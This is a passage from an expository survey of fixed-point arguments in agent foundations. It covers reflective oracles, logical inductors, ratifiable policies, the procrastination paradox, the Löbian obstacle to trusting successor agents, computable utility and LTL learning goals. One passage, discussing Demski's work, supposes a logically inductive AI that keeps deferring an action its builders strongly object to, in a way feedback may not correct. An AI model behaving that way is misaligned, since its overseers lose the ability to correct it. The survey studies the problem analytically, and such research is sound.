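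To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues treat the oracle's answer probabilities and the output probabilities of all machines as one infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Such lists form a compact, convex set. A permitted response to a list sets the answer to each query (M, p) to 1 if the list puts M above p and to 0 if it puts M below p, and leaves it free if they are equal. It also replaces each machine's output probability by the average over the states it could reach in one step of computation. A list that is a permitted response to itself yields a reflective oracle. The proof checks that the graph is closed by taking limits of sequences, which is enough because a countable product of intervals has a metric. (Cole Wyeth raised this point in a comment on Benya Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015).)

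An agent can now choose between two actions with a single query to the oracle. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 does so more than half the time, and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle's randomisation determines how often the agent takes each action.

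When several such agents interact, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also arises from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, for example, both agents play heads with probability one half. The agents give up control over ties. An agent can't follow the rule "if the options are exactly equal, choose heads", because the oracle may respond to an exact tie as it would to a small difference. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since under some reflective oracles every agent in an endless line leaves a button for a later one to press.

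### Traders that react to prices

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, uses Brouwer's theorem to build a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy a program can produce in polynomial time from exploiting the market, which roughly means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

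Each day the market maker sets prices knowing how a trader will respond to them. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, no price clears the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares a trader buys to depend continuously on the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

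The proof adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader buys 10 × (0.5 − v) shares at price v. At a price of 0.45 it buys half a share, so the adjusted price is 0.95. At 0.5 it buys nothing, so the price doesn't change. With many sentences, the possible prices form a cube, and Brouwer's theorem gives a point in it that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At that point, any sentence the trader still buys must have a price of 1, and any sentence it still sells must have a price of 0, so it can't profit from either trade.

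An approximate fixed point is enough. A program can find one by trying lists of rational prices until it reaches a list at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps the trader's total gain below a dollar forever. To deal with all the traders at once, the algorithm limits how much each can lose and then combines them into a single trader.

The inductor also handles a sequence of liar-like sentences, the nth of which is true exactly when its price on day n is below a threshold p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices tend to p. With p = 0.8, the prices come so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on, and the sentences look 80 per cent likely to be true. The inductor's trust in its own later beliefs has a similar limit. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the inductor learns that it will later give such a sentence a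 probability of exactly 0.5, it now gives the sentence a probability close to 0. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

### What it costs to blur a threshold

All three constructions exclude agents with an exact, deterministic cutoff on their own credences. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that blurring the cutoff loses almost no expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility usually has its cutoff where its options are equally good, so randomising at that point loses nothing, and smoothing around it loses only a little. Suppose acting is better than not acting by 0.5 − q at forecast q, and the agent uses the ramp from 0.49 to 0.51. Its expected loss is greatest at forecasts of 0.495 and 0.505, where it takes the worse action a quarter of the time and loses 0.005 when it does, an average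 of 0.00125. A narrower ramp loses less. Real agents also have limited precision, which is how Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition on traders.

The reply is weaker if the cutoff is a rule, for example that an agent must never act once its credence in some event reaches one half. The agent may then care a great deal about which side of the cutoff it is on. It can still obey the rule by moving the whole ramp below the cutoff. If it always acts when the forecast q is at most 0.48, never acts when q is at least 0.5, and acts with probability 25 − 50q in between, the accurate forecast is about 0.49. The agent gives up only the requirement that it always act below one half. That seems a small sacrifice for most purposes, but an agent that also insists on this requirement can't have an accurate forecast of its own behaviour in every situation.

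A fixed point can also be hard to reach. With the original ramp, a forecaster who starts at 0.501 and keeps replacing the forecast with the agent's response gets 0.45, then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A steeper ramp brings the agent closer to its original rule and makes its response more sensitive to small errors in the forecast.

### Environments that react to the learner's policy

An environment can also react to predictions of an agent's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, 2021) studies learning agents in such situations. The agents estimate the value of each action from the rewards that have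 followed it, while the environment's behaviour depends on the agent's current policy.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" calls a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given how the environment responds to that policy, and proves that value-based reinforcement learning agents can't converge to any other kind. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor has done, so only the policy of always taking both is ratifiable. The agent therefore can't converge to taking one box, even though it would earn much more with that policy.

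If the environment depends continuously on the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, by a fixed-point argument like Kakutani's. Suppose a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo and wants to avoid Death, who will be waiting in one of them. If Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does, choosing each city half the time is ratifiable. If Death instead always goes to the city the traveller is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, his response is discontinuous and no policy is ratifiable, because every policy sends the traveller to Death's city at least half the time when the other city is safe.

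Convergence is also less clear in this second environment. A learner might favour one city and then the other by shrinking margins, finding Death in each about equally often, and could approach an even split even though that policy isn't ratifiable. Continuity doesn't guarantee convergence. Bell and colleagues describe environments that have a ratifiable policy to which their agents normally can't converge, so these agents never settle on a policy.

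### Players that learn about one another

Kakutani's theorem shows that reflective oracles exist but not how to find one, and the original construction left it unclear whether a program could approximate any of them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that a program can approximate some of them, for machines with two possible output symbols. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any finite number of symbols. The program produces a series of guesses at such an oracle's answer probabilities that converge to the right values, though it can't compute how close each guess is.

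The paper applies these oracles to a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player that begins by assigning positive probability to its opponents' actual strategies, a "grain of truth", can learn to predict them. But if the opponents are learning in the same way, their strategies depend on their beliefs about the player. The problem is to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses of a player that is uncertain which strategies in the class its opponents are using.

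It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief about which member of the class an opponent is using. One example, for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. However, this class works for one known game, and economists had proved several impossibility results for richer ones.

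Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for every reasonable set of beliefs over the class. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game can use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response then tends to 1.

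The same agents are still excluded. The self-contradicting machine must still give each output half the time, whichever reflective oracle it uses. The players also maximise discounted rewards, which makes their utility functions continuous on histories. This restriction is separate from continuity in their forecasts.

### Can one space contain every continuous policy?

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked whether a space of agents could include every continuous policy for responding to agents in that space. Each agent in the space X observes another agent and then acts with a probability that depends continuously on which agent it observed, so its policy is a continuous function from X to the interval [0, 1]. Garrabrant wanted a space X for which the map from agents to their policies is continuous and every continuous function from X to [0, 1] is some agent's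 policy.

The question concerns a converse to a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. Suppose such a map exists, and write e(a, b) for the probability with which agent a acts after observing agent b. For any continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself, f(e(a, a)) is a continuous policy, so it belongs to some agent c. When c observes itself, it acts with probability e(c, c) = f(e(c, c)), which is a fixed point of f. The same argument underlies Cantor's theorem and the unsolvability of the halting problem. Those proofs use a function without a fixed point, such as one that swaps yes and no, to show that no complete list exists. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so the usual diagonal argument doesn't settle Garrabrant's question.

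Comments on the post give partial negative answers. David Simmons proved that no locally compact Polish space works, a class that includes the real line and Cantor space. The underlying problem is that describing a policy can take much more precision than the policy itself uses. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ yes-or-no policies that depend on the first n bits of another agent's description, so specifying one of them takes 2ⁿ bits. A policy that reads ten bits can therefore need 1,024 bits to describe. Another commenter objects, correctly, that continuous agents can't play Matching Pennies perfectly, since the best reply jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes one half. The agents lose little, though, because close to one half either choice wins about half the time.

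*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gives a general negative answer, for all spaces on which the set of policies has a suitable topology, but the argument seems to have a gap. It relies on a structure that satisfies RCA₀, a weak axiom system that, roughly, permits only computable constructions, and on a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself that has no fixed point in this structure. But RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which implies that every such function has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem goes beyond RCA₀ only in two or more dimensions. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes McCallum's results without reproducing the proofs, so the topological question is best regarded as open.

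McCallum also proposes a weaker arrangement that uses two topologies on the same set of agents, a finer one when agents determine policies and a coarser one when other agents observe them. According to the survey, this needs an extra condition, which doesn't follow from the existence of a continuous map onto the policies.

Changing the setting gives a positive answer. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) replaces continuity with computability relative to a reflective oracle. Agents are then programs, and a single program can simulate all of their policies, including its own. Brouwer's theorem follows by Lawvere's argument, but the proof is circular because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem. *The Countable Reals* (2024) instead constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which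 the natural numbers map onto all infinite sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. In that universe, Lawvere's argument yields Brouwer's theorem directly.

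## A button that only has to be pressed eventually

A forecast can fit everything that a group of agents does and still be false. In one example, an endless line of agents share the goal that some agent presses a button, no matter which agent or when. At step n, agent n either presses the button or leaves it to agent n + 1. Each agent follows the seemingly sensible rule of pressing the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

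Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or prove that a later agent will press it. If agent 2's proofs are reliable, someone will press the button either way, so agent 1 leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in a technical note from a December 2013 workshop, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

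The agents' utility is 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, so pressing it at once is optimal. They fail to press it because of what they believe about their successors.

### A press at no finite step

Let each agent n have a theory Tₙ, a set of axioms that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic. Let Dₙ be the statement "some agent after agent n presses". Agent n presses exactly when Tₙ does not prove Dₙ. Suppose each theory proves the next one sound, meaning that for every statement φ, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Then Tₙ proves Dₙ, and the proof has two cases.

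- If agent n + 1 presses, Dₙ is true.
- If agent n + 1 doesn't press, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Dₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, Dₙ₊₁ is true, and Dₙ follows from it.

So every agent finds its proof, nobody presses, and every theory in the series proves something false.

The theories needn't contradict themselves, though. Checking the proof that any particular agent has found takes only arithmetic, so each theory also proves "agent 1 doesn't press", "agent 2 doesn't press", and so on for every number. A proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and no finite number of them rules out a later press. A model of Tₙ is a mathematical structure in which everything Tₙ proves is true. It must contain a step at which an agent presses, but that step can't be 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary number. Such a model is called nonstandard because it contains the ordinary numbers and extra elements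 larger than all of them.

In his note, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends arithmetic and proves the next one sound, every theory in the series has only nonstandard models. The button argument is enough to prove this when a program can list the theories and their axioms, which must be possible if agents are to write down the axioms their successors will use.

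Every agent is certain that the button will be pressed, but the press comes later than any time that ever arrives. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a series of theories in 2013. Fallenstein (2013) observes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound, so looking for contradictions won't expose the error.

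### Agents that build their successors

An agent that can rewrite its own program needs some reason to trust the result. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) model such an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted component that proposes alternatives. The agent accepts an alternative only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The alternatives include building a successor and doing nothing, which leaves an identical agent in charge at the next step.

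Suppose the successor works in the same way. The agent can't list everything its successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will depart from its default only after proving that this does no harm, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both agents use the same theory T, the second claim requires T to prove its own soundness. T would then prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. More specifically, by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ.

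An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore can't justify handing over to an exact copy of itself by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. It is a serious handicap for an agent that is supposed to improve itself, but it does get the button pressed, because an agent that can't show that its successor will press the button has to press it itself. For this reason, they describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Any method that restores trust in successors could bring the paradox back.

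One method is to give the agent a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the assumption that T₀ is sound, T₂ adds the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to one that uses T₆, and this can continue for seven handovers, until an agent uses T₀. If none of the earlier agents presses the button, that last agent has to. The method works because the handovers must end at T₀, but this also means the agent can't go on building successors indefinitely.

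Fallenstein's own series of theories never ends, and all of its theories are sound. However, each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound. Consistency is enough for some goals. Suppose a successor's theory proves "the world is never destroyed", and a program can check whether the world still exists at any given step. If the statement were false, the world would be destroyed at some step t. The theory could prove this by checking step t, and would then contradict itself. A consistent theory is therefore always right when it proves a "never" statement of this kind. But it can prove a false "eventually" statement, as the theories in the button problem do, because no finite check can refute one.

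Tₙ consists of arithmetic and one further axiom: if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Assume that ZFC is consistent. For any particular n, arithmetic can prove by direct calculation that n encodes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

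To see that T₀ is consistent, first suppose that ZFC is not, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ is plain arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove all of these theories consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent ZFC can't do this. The other theories are also consistent, since an inconsistency in any of them would make every earlier theory inconsistent, including T₀.

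This series can handle goals like the lamp keeper's but not goals like the lamp breaker's. The claim that the keeper's utility is at least 1 is false only if the lamp goes dark at some definite step. In general, if a utility function is upper semicontinuous, a finite stretch of history is enough to refute any false claim that utility is at least c. Upper semicontinuity is also the half of continuity that guarantees a best policy.

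Discounting gives the button this property. Suppose a press at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. A successor that promises a utility of at least 0.5 must press within the first seven steps, because a press at step 8 is worth only about 0.48. Fallenstein and Soares show that with computable discounted utilities, the claim that one action is at least as good as another has the "never" form: the first action's rewards so far, plus the most it could still earn, never fall below what the second has already earned. An endless line of agents can then rely on each other's proofs about utility. An agent with the discounted button would press at once, since pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9.

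### Certainty that nothing supports

The paradox doesn't depend on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares note that the probabilistic logic of Christiano and his co-authors, designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. Jessica Taylor gave a simple version for agents that consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may also consult the oracle.

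Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses. Agent i asks the oracle whether bᵢ₊₁ reaches 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, the oracle must answer no, and the agent presses. If bᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, it equals the threshold, so the oracle may give either answer and the agent may or may not press.

The number bᵢ is the probability that agent i's machine outputs 1, which it does if agent i presses or if the machine for agent i + 1 outputs 1. Agent i's machine queries the oracle for the binary digits of the required probability one at a time, because running the next machine directly would never finish, since each machine would have to run the one after it. After each digit it tosses a coin, and at the first head it stops and outputs that digit. This produces a 1 with the right probability, after two digits on average.

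Every bᵢ must equal 1. If some bᵢ were below 1, then bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, since it can't be larger than bᵢ. Agent i would then press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. So any reflective oracle must assign probability 1 to an eventual press. Now suppose that nobody presses. The only remaining condition is that bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁ for every i, which holds if they all equal 1. Each value is correct given the next one, and because there is no last agent, the conditions never require anyone to press.

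Fallenstein suggested requiring utility functions to be continuous in the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference, and then proving that the agents behave optimally. Discounting shows why this might work. Let vᵢ be the expected utility from step i on, where each step of delay multiplies utility by 0.9. If nobody presses, then vᵢ = 0.9vᵢ₊₁ for every i. Applying this equation k times gives v₁ = 0.9ᵏvₖ₊₁, which is at most 0.9ᵏ because no utility is above 1. This holds for every k, so v₁ is 0. The oracle can therefore no longer assign a positive expected utility to waiting if nobody ever presses, and agent 1, who can get 1 by pressing, presses. A 1 per cent chance at each step that the line of agents ends would have a similar effect.

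Another response is that the agents' reasoning is invalid. Each agent shows that it can safely wait if its successor can be relied on. This is the inductive step of a proof that has no base case. The proof would have a base case if the line of agents were finite, or if the first agent set a counter that went down by one with every delay and an agent with the counter at zero had to press the button. The ladder of theories from T₇ to T₀ is such a counter.

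The counter preserves the original goal, while continuity replaces it with one that has a soft deadline. For a single button, the counter seems the better fix because any starting value works. It is less attractive for an agent that should keep improving itself without limit. If later presses are also worth more, no starting value is best, so choosing one recreates the waiting problem. Taylor leaned towards requiring continuity but was unsure, because it would imply that a civilisation that lasts long enough is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

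Some readers find the paradox hard to take seriously because no real line of agents is endless. If the line had a known last step, the final agent would press the button and the others could rightly rely on it. The worry is that even in the endless case, a person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, so a formal account of good reasoning that doesn't capture this is incomplete. This is a reason for caution about the account, but weaker evidence that an actual system would fail.

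### No program can evaluate the goal

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses the button to argue that a rational agent's utility function doesn't have to be computable. Demski argues against "reductive utility", the view that utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the world and that a program can evaluate this function. In Demski's version, pressing the button on any day gives a utility of 10, and never pressing it gives −10.

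A history can be written as a sequence with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. If some program could evaluate this utility to within 1, then on the history 000… it would stop and output a number between −11 and −9 after reading only finitely many symbols, say n. On a history that begins with n zeros and continues with a 1, the program would read the same n symbols and output the same number, but the correct utility is 10. So no program can evaluate this utility to within 1.

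This is the general argument that computable utility functions are continuous, applied to one history. The program's answer depends on only a finite part of its input.

For any computable utility function u, compactness gives a single horizon that covers these stretches for all histories. Fix a precision and consider the finite strings after which the program still needs to read another symbol. Suppose there were infinitely many. Each step offers only finitely many symbols, so some infinite history would have all of its initial stretches among these strings. The program would never stop on that history, which contradicts the assumption that it can evaluate u everywhere. So there are finitely many such strings, and a horizon H one step beyond the longest is enough for every history. A program can find H by exploring the tree of possible strings until it has an answer on every branch. A function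 that is continuous but not computable also has a horizon for each precision, but there may be no program that finds it.

A program can still approximate the button's utility from below, as it can the lamp breaker's, but not from above, because a utility of 10 always remains possible. If programs could approximate it from both directions, we could run them together until their estimates were close enough, and the utility function would be computable.

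A defender of reductive utility can welcome this result, as Demski acknowledges, since it removes the procrastination paradox and others like it. The main argument for requiring computability is that an agent must be able to calculate with its utility function. That is plausible if the agent chooses by evaluating complete histories one after another. But the agent with the button can press it on the first day without evaluating histories this way, much as the lamp keeper can leave the lamp on.

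The argument's force depends partly on what a utility function is. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild distinguishes a behaviourist reading, on which a utility function is only a way for someone else to describe the agent's preferences, from a mentalist one, on which utilities are real features of the agent's mind. On the behaviourist reading, the agent need not calculate utilities itself. Lopez-Wild still gives two reasons to ask when an agent maximises the expectation of a computable utility function. First, humans, animals and algorithms are probably all computable agents, and requiring only computability, a much weaker demand than efficiency, keeps the theory general. Second, a scientist who wants to predict choices needs a utility function that can be calculated, but when there are infinitely many outcomes, the classical theorem may establish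 only that some utility function exists.

If u is computable, a program can confirm any strict preference between lotteries over finitely many histories by calculating their expected utilities with increasing precision until it is clear which is larger. Suppose the agent with the button compares a history h with a fair coin toss between a press and no press. The toss has an expected utility of 0, so the agent strictly prefers it exactly when h contains no press. Any program that confirmed this preference after reading finitely many days of h would also confirm it, wrongly, for a history that matches h on those days but has a press on the next. A theorem that guarantees a computable utility function on histories therefore has to exclude this agent, although its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

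### Expected utilities of events

Demski proposes starting from events instead of complete histories, following Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and Ethan Bolker's axioms for it. An event is a proposition such as "nobody presses in the first three days". The agent assigns each event a probability P and an expected utility V, but need not assign either to a complete history. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms contain no complete histories, because adding detail can always divide an event into smaller ones.

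The two assignments have to fit together. If events A and B can't both happen, the expected utility of "A or B" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will never press. It divides the remaining 3/4 among the days, giving 3/8 to a first press on day 1, 3/16 to day 2, 3/32 to day 3, and so on. The probability that it will ever press is 3/4, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press falls to 3/(3 + 2ⁿ).

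| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.429 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 0.273 | −4.55 |
| 5 | 0.086 | −8.29 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −9.94 |

The numbers satisfy the averaging rule. On day 1 there is a 3/8 chance of a press, which is worth 10, and a 5/8 chance of no press, which leaves an expected utility of 2, so the average is 5. Each update takes a few steps of arithmetic, and the agent never has to find out whether it is in the history of all zeros. Since pressing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth less, the agent presses immediately. Demski presents this only as a demonstration that an agent can update discontinuous preferences coherently, not as a solution to the procrastination paradox.

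Bolker's axioms include their own continuity condition, which applies when a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, narrows to a limiting event. If the agent prefers some other event to the limit, it must also prefer that event to every event far enough along the sequence. The agent in the table satisfies this condition, at least for the events "no press in the first n days", which narrow to "never a press" and whose expected utilities approach −10. An agent that still valued "no press in the first n days" at 10 for every n, while valuing "never a press" at −10, would violate it. For excluding endless procrastination, this condition is better than continuity on histories, because it rules out the agent's false confidence that it will press later but still allows the goal of pressing eventually.

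One could also keep a utility function but give it only two possible inputs, "someone presses" and "nobody ever presses". The function is then trivial to evaluate, and all the difficulty lies in determining the probability of a press.

Vanessa Kosoy's main technical objection, in a review of Demski's post, concerns that probability. Suppose someone picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. It is easy to simulate this for any finite number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute it.

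If we knew the first n binary digits of Ω, we could run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that had halted reached the number given by these digits. Any program of at most n bits that was still running would never halt, since its probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ would push the total above Ω. This would tell us which programs of up to n bits halt. No general method can do this for every n, so Ω is uncomputable, and so is the agent's expected utility, 20Ω − 10.

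This can't happen with a computable utility function. Given any computable probability distribution over histories, a program can find the horizon H for the required precision and average over the finitely many strings of that length. A computable utility function therefore has computable expectations in every computable environment, while Demski's approach requires checking them case by case. Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility function will have computable expectations for all the events that matter, which Demski's example doesn't show.

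The objection limits Demski's proposal without refuting it. An agent that can press the button itself doesn't need to know Ω, because pressing it gives a utility of 10, which is more than the random program's expected utility of 20Ω − 10 whatever Ω is. If the agent must instead choose between the random program and a sure utility of 3, it needs to know whether Ω is above 0.65. If Ω is above 0.65, the agent could eventually confirm this by running more programs for longer, which gives better and better lower bounds on Ω. But no general procedure will confirm that a chance of this kind is too low whenever it is.

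Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Kosoy thinks researchers should first understand the computable case thoroughly, which they are still far from doing. Kosoy does agree with Demski that utility should depend on things the agent cares about and not on the microscopic details of physics. But Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's own framework, can do this without giving up utility functions.

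### Believing that one will stop

Demski would rather build on logical induction than on the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. The agent's expected utilities then don't have to be exact, as long as no efficient trader can exploit the way they change over time. In the simple button problem, such an agent presses as soon as it has any doubt that it will press later.

Demski concedes, however, that the agent could procrastinate forever if waiting has some real benefit. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program halts or whether a procrastinator ever stops. An agent can keep giving a high probability to "I will press eventually" without ever being incoherent, which Demski compares to believing consistently in nonstandard numbers. Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem because the people who built such a system might object strongly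 to its behaviour, and it isn't obvious what feedback would correct it.

A small benefit from waiting may not be enough to produce this failure. Suppose that pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing is worth −10. Waiting on day t can gain at most 1/t and risks losing about 20, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of never pressing is below about 1/(20t), which is 1 in 2,000 on day 100 and 1 in 200,000 on day 10,000. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for a statement tends to zero only if its axioms refute the statement. If the agent never pressed, true axioms couldn't refute "I never press", so its probability would eventually exceed the shrinking threshold, and the agent would press after all. This assumes that the agent knows what pressing is worth, which an agent that has never pressed might not.

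In a later comment, Demski separates three claims that the original post combined: that agents can have beliefs about events without having beliefs about complete worlds, that they can assign utilities to events in the same way, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange when expectations over events are the starting point. Demski calls the original contrast with reductive utility "a false dichotomy for illustration". Separating the claims narrows the disagreement with Kosoy, because someone can accept the first two and still require utility functions to be computable. Kosoy ends the review unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

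In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the question of when an agent can trust its successors. They consider agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, since Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

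In their most informative theorem, Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent has to know how its later self will decide, but it doesn't have to predict what that self will do. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it could name now. An agent in the endless line can easily expect this of its successor, but its expectation is wrong. The theorem gives conditions for trust but doesn't guarantee that the estimates behind the trust are accurate.

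Demski and colleagues think later work can considerably relax the limits on self-modification, but can't remove them for agents that have to learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether an infinite chain of self-modifications is a good idea, because it won't have observed the consequences by any finite time.

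## Learning goals that hold forever or never

A learning agent has made only finitely many observations at any given time, but its goal may concern everything it will ever do. For example, it may have to stay out of some area forever or keep returning to a charging station. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, often write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. The usual alternative is to reward the agent at each step, but rewards that produce the intended behaviour are hard to find.

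An LTL formula combines statements about a single step, such as "the agent is in A", using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. G means "always from now on" and F means "now or at some later step", so "always avoid A" is G ¬A and "eventually reach B" is F B. "Return to C infinitely often" is G F C, which requires that at every step the agent is in C then or later. The agent's utility is 1 if its history satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability of satisfying the formula. The lamp keeper's goal is of the "always avoid" kind, and the lamp breaker's is of the "eventually reach" kind.

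### Closed and open goals

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) divide the requirements on a program into safety properties, which forbid something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good. If the bad thing happens, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. The good thing must remain possible whatever has happened so far, but it needn't happen at any particular point. It can consist of infinitely many events, as when a program has to keep making progress.

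In the product topology, a set of histories is open if every history in it has an initial stretch that guarantees membership, whatever comes later. A set is closed if its complement is open. The histories that enter A form an open set because nothing later can undo the entry, so "always avoid A" is closed. "Eventually reach B" is open for the same reason. Alpern and Schneider show that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which contain histories arbitrarily close to every history.

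| Goal | Set of histories | What a finite stretch can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid A for 100 steps | closed and open | success or failure |
| Always avoid A | closed | failure only |
| Eventually reach B | open | success only |
| Return to C infinitely often | neither | neither |

A utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1 is continuous exactly when the set of histories with utility 1 is both closed and open. Because the space of histories is compact, the utility of every history is then determined by some fixed time, the same for all histories. The goal with a deadline is the only one in the table with a continuous utility function.

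### Two environments that look the same

The standard model of a learner's environment is a Markov decision process. It has finitely many states, and each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The learner knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. It takes N samples by acting and observing the next state, with the option of starting again, and then must choose a policy.

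PAC-learnability requires the learner's policy to be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them and couldn't tell when it had taken enough.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed, finite number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Once the agent reaches the good or bad state, it can't leave. The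 two environments differ only in which action leads to which state.

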